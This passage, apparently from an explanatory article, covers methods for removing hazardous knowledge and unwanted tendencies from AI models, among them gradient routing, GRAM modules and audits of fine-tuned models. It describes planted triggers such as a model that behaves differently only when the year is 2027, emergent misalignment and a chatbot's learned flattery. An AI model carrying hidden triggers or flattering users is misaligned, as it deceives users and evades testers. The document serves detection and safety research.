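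Suppression doesn't always preserve the hidden feature. When Samanta and colleagues also trained the compressing layer, B's contribution shrank to about a hundredth of its original size, and restoring the threshold no longer helped. This was partly because B was interfering with the other 15 outputs, so training them weakened it. More flexible classifiers could still detect traces of B. Freezing the early layers and training only the last ones is therefore likely to hide a feature, while training the whole network may or may not remove it.

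Training can put two features on one axis without anyone intending it. When the network learned its own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in about 5% of runs. The share rose to 48% when the researchers made A and B least likely to occur together. Sharing an axis can do little harm when two features rarely occur together. Hazardous virology may likewise overlap with an unrelated subject, which a developer wouldn't think to test after removing the virology. That is only an extrapolation from a 16-feature network, and making the features less likely to occur together in these runs also made the features themselves less common.

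### Old neurons behind new tendencies

Dispositions seem to rely on existing parts of the model even more than facts do. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models with emergent misalignment, subliminally learned preferences and planted triggers. They concluded that the fine-tuning had reused functions neurons had learned in pretraining.

Access to the models' internals made the tendencies easier to find. According to 新智元, Shone and Dunlap asked Claude Opus 5.5 to identify the hidden behaviour of each of 58 fine-tuned models. Claude was right 40% of the time when given only the models' outputs, 61% when it could also strengthen the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it also had readings from the neurons. One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The behaviour never appeared in testing because no prompt mentioned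 2027, but Claude identified it in all three attempts when it had the neuron readings.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports that persona features like those in GPT-4o also strengthen when Llama and Qwen models become misaligned. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, which is both a strength and a weakness. The autoencoder can describe changes only in terms of features the model already had, so it would show old features even if fine-tuning had also created new ones. Shone and Dunlap compare individual neurons, which doesn't require a trained dictionary of features, so their method is less open to this objection.

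Traces may also be unusually clear in models that researchers fine-tune for experiments. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models. In many cases, the change in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text was enough to identify the fine-tuning topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the change corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments", even on random web pages. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this effect. The flattering chatbot learned from varied conversations, so its tendency to flatter may be much harder to locate than a preference that researchers trained into a model with a few thousand similar examples.

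The same neurons can contribute to more than one tendency. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of neurons as responsible for safe behaviour in several language models. Changing only the activations of these neurons restored more than 90% of the models' safety performance. But they overlapped heavily with the neurons most important for helpfulness, and safety and helpfulness needed different patterns of activity in the shared neurons. Deleting those neurons would damage both tendencies, so a developer would have to change how the model uses them, as further fine-tuning does.

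### Reserving weights before training

If training doesn't separate a topic from everything else by itself, a developer can force the separation. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this called gradient routing.

The developer first reserves some of the model's weights for content that may need to be removed, and marks the training text that contains it. For each batch, the training procedure calculates a gradient for every weight, as usual. Before updating the weights, it multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. On marked text, the mask blocks or weakens updates to the general weights but allows updates to the reserved weights. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

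The two-weight model from the subliminal learning example shows why this works. Suppose the model predicts w + r, where w is a general weight and r is a reserved one, and both start at 0. The right answer for virology text is 1. Ordinary training again ends with both weights at 0.5, so deleting r leaves half the knowledge behind. With routing, only r can change on virology text, so r rises to 1 and deleting it removes all of the knowledge.

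Marking is never perfect, and here routing has an advantage over filtering. Suppose a tenth of the virology text has no mark and updates both weights. The marked text has usually taught r most of the answer already, so the remaining error is small and gives w little reason to change. If m is the marked share and the two kinds of text are evenly mixed, w finishes at

w = (1 − m)/(2 − m)

which is 0.09 when m is 0.9. A filter that missed the same tenth would leave a model with only w to learn from it, and with enough passes through that text w would reach 1.

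The advantage shrinks when the general part of the model is much larger than the reserved part, as it normally is. If unmarked text moves the general part ten times as fast, the formula becomes

w = 10(1 − m)/(1 + 10(1 − m))

and missing a tenth of the text leaves 0.5. Bringing that down to 0.09 requires marking 99%.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a stricter version of gradient routing, called selective gradient masking, to address this problem. During training on marked text, the method sets the updates to all general weights to zero. The researchers used it to remove one language from a small bilingual model, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, it balanced forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest better than either filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times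 as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU.

### Sixteen models from one training run

Even when filtering works, a company that wants one model with virology knowledge for an approved laboratory and another without it for the public has to train twice. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to avoid this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

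GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The model trains on general text in the usual way. On virology text, it can use all its existing knowledge to make predictions, but training updates only the virology module. The module can thus build on general biology without the general weights being trained directly on the virology papers.

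The main experiment had four modules, for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized hazardous code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Producing them by filtering the data would take 16 runs. Like sharded training, GRAM keeps the effect of certain data in a replaceable part. But it divides the data by subject instead of at random, and its modules share one general model, so it doesn't have to combine many weak models.

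Anthropic and AE Studio first tried GRAM on a small model trained on children's stories, with a separate module for each topic. Each version with modules switched off performed almost identically to a model trained from scratch without those topics. With the four sensitive subjects, deleting a module removed the matching ability about as well as filtering the training data did, without lowering general performance. When the models were then trained on a small amount of the removed material, the GRAM model resisted relearning it about as well as the filtered model, whereas a model unlearned after training quickly regained the knowledge.

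They repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the gap between having a module on and off widened as the models grew. This is encouraging, since larger models might have been better at picking up the missing subject from general text. But the largest model was less than a five-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they could use what they had learned.

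Someone who defines forgetting by comparison with a retrained model would want close agreement with a filtered model, but similar prediction scores don't provide an (ε, δ) guarantee. GRAM can't help the woman who withdraws her medical record, because the company would have had to give her record its own module before training. It suits subjects that a developer knows in advance are sensitive.

GRAM matches filtering, so it also shares filtering's weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Hacking is a likely example. If Kimi K3.1 Pro learned most of its new hacking ability from ordinary programming, as Moonshot's comparison suggests, the same ability in a GRAM model would form in the general weights, and switching off the security module would not remove it.

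### Routing a tendency

Gradient routing can separate behaviours as well as subjects, at least in a simple setting. Cloud and colleagues trained a small reinforcement learner so that different modules were responsible for different behaviours, using labels for only some of the data. Whether a developer could do the same with flattery in a language model depends largely on how the training data is labelled.

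Virology papers are easy to recognize, but most of the examples behind a chatbot's flattery may not be. If the engineers could mark only a tenth of them, deleting the module would leave 0.9 of the tendency, according to the formula with the larger general part. That is better than the ridge calculation, where deleting a tenth of 1,000 examples leaves about 0.999, but the chatbot would still flatter users. The habits that Rosser and Lee studied would be even harder to remove this way, since some appeared after training on coding or science problems that no one would think to mark.

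It could help to mark replies by origin. A company that knows which model wrote each reply, as OLMo 2's developers did, could send all replies from a suspect model to one module without judging them individually. This would work even for the strings of numbers in subliminal learning. But the general weights stay frozen on every marked reply, so if the suspect replies also teach the model to explain tax law or write clear code, those skills go into the module too. Removing the module then removes them along with the flattery.

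Inoculation prompting works similarly, using an instruction instead of the module, but it leaves the learned flattery in the weights, where a related cue can bring it out. Deleting a module would remove whatever flattery the module held, along with any cue that depended on it.
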